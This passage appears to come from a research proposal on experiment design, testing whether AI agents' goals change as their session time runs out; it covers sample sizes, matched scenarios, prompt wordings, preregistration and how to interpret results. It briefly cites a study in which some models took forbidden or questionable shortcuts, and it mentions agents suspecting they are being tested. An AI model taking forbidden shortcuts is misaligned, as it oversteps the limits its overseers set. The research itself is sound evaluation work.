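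The share measured over all 20 actions is a more sensitive outcome. If that share varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 35 independent episodes in each short condition would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. The sample size should be counted in episodes rather than actions. The 5,800 actions in 290 episodes are not independent, because an agent that has opened one unfamiliar file may be more likely to open the next.

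With the same standard deviation and 290 episodes per condition, the 95% interval around the 10-point difference would be about 7.6 to 12.4. The interval for the remaining 2 points would be −0.4 to 4.4, even if the baseline of 8 were exactly right. Detecting a true remainder of 2 points would take about 880 episodes in each of the two short conditions.

### Repeats, scenarios and wordings

These calculations assume independence, so they rule out running one scenario 290 times. That would show precisely how the agent behaves with one set of invoices and files, but not whether it would behave the same way with another. For example, *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same GLM-5.1 configuration five times on each of 32 coding test cases. The agent completed 15 of them every time and failed one every time, so on half of the cases the extra runs only repeated the first result.

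The intraclass correlation measures how alike repeats of a scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m repeats per scenario and a correlation of r, n episodes are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark. If the correlation were similar here, ten repeats of each of 29 scenarios (290 episodes) would be equivalent to 46 independent episodes at 0.59 and 30 at 0.95. At 0.59, even unlimited repeats of the 29 scenarios would be equivalent to no more than 49 independent episodes.

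In matched scenarios, the same invoices, files, questions and option order appear in all four conditions, so the experimenter can compare conditions within each scenario. Unusually interesting files then raise exploration in every condition and have less influence on the difference between conditions. Zhang and colleagues similarly used matched pairs and compared the two versions within each model, so that models with more runs did not dominate the results.

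Even with matching, repeating scenarios can't replace adding more of them, because the effect of the horizon may vary between scenarios. Suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of 12 points across scenarios. With 29 scenarios, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below about 2.2 points, however many repeats there are. With 290 scenarios, the limit is about 0.7 points. It is usually better to write 290 scenarios and run each once in every condition, for 1,160 episodes in total, than to repeat fewer scenarios. The scenarios should differ in more than names and numbers, since 290 copies of one template could all share the same flaw.

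The analysis should also account for this structure. The experimenter can do this by resampling whole scenarios, keeping the four episodes of each together. For example, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that two Gemini models took forbidden or questionable shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models did. Treating all 1,680 episodes as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 19 points. The researchers instead resampled whole tasks, of which there were only seven, and got an interval of 5.2 to 26.6 points.

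The notice needs several wordings for the same reason. Bose describes a study by Pagliaro that tested eight models for 11 biases. For most of the biases, the choice of prompt wording caused more uncertainty than chance variation between trials. Five wordings could each appear in 58 of the 290 scenarios, with each scenario keeping the same wording across the four conditions. "Session K7 ends in 20 minutes" and "20 minutes remain in session K7" should produce similar effects. If only one of the five wordings has an effect, the result applies only to that wording.

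### Fixing the analysis in advance

Episodes are cheap to run, so an experimenter can easily try many prompts and report only the one that worked. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that this kind of search produces false positives. Suppose the horizon has no effect, and the experimenter pilots 40 scenarios once at each horizon. If the share of exploration has a standard deviation of 15 points, the quarter of scenarios with the largest falls will show an average fall of about 27 points by chance. Using the same episodes to choose those scenarios and to estimate the effect is circular analysis, which Järviniemi and colleagues took explicit measures to avoid. The experimenter can pilot freely as long as the final estimate comes from new episodes.

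Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the main data. The plan should name the model, harness and settings, and include the full text of the scenarios and notices. It should also state how the experimenter will calculate the fixed-goal baseline, including the range of beliefs and the form of diminishing returns. Choosing the baseline after seeing the results could make almost any fall look like a goal shift, or explain it away. The plan should also give the main outcome, the number of episodes, the rules for failed or refused runs, and any scenarios or wordings tried in the pilot and dropped.

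Exploration would be the main outcome. The four shares add up to 100%, so if exploration falls, at least one other share must rise, and that rise is not separate evidence. Tests of the other three shares should correct for the higher chance of a false positive. The Holm correction does this by comparing the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

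### Conclusions that each pattern allows

The table lists some possible results for exploration, in percentage points, assuming that each fall is measured precisely enough to distinguish it from the others and that agents knew how long their own session had left.

| Fall, own horizon | Fall, unrelated horizon | Fall the baseline predicts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The time left has no detectable effect on exploration |
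| 0 | 0 | 8 | Agents explore more than the baseline predicts; they may value exploration more when time is short, or know the limit without using it |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | The mention of a deadline explains the fall |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | The mention of a deadline and a sensible response to having less time explain the fall |
| 15 | 5 | 8 | There may be a small goal shift, but errors in the baseline could explain it |
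| 15 | 5 | 0 | A goal shift away from exploration is the best explanation, if the other checks agree |

For the last row, those checks are that agents suspected a test about equally often in the two short conditions, that agents under the short horizon did not make more mistakes when one option was better in every respect, and that exploration fell with most of the wordings and in a second harness. If exploration fell only when the prompt named the psychological theory, imitation would be the better explanation. If it fell in only one harness, the conclusion should apply only to agents in that harness.

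The other three shares would then show what replaced exploration. If the agent only valued exploration less, it would divide the freed actions among invoices, users and notes in the same proportions as before. In the invented results, the agent spends the same share on invoices in both short conditions, but users and notes each gain 5 points when the short session is its own. With a baseline of zero and enough episodes to confirm those gains, the experimenter could report that agents with little time left gave less weight to exploration and more to users and successors relative to invoices.
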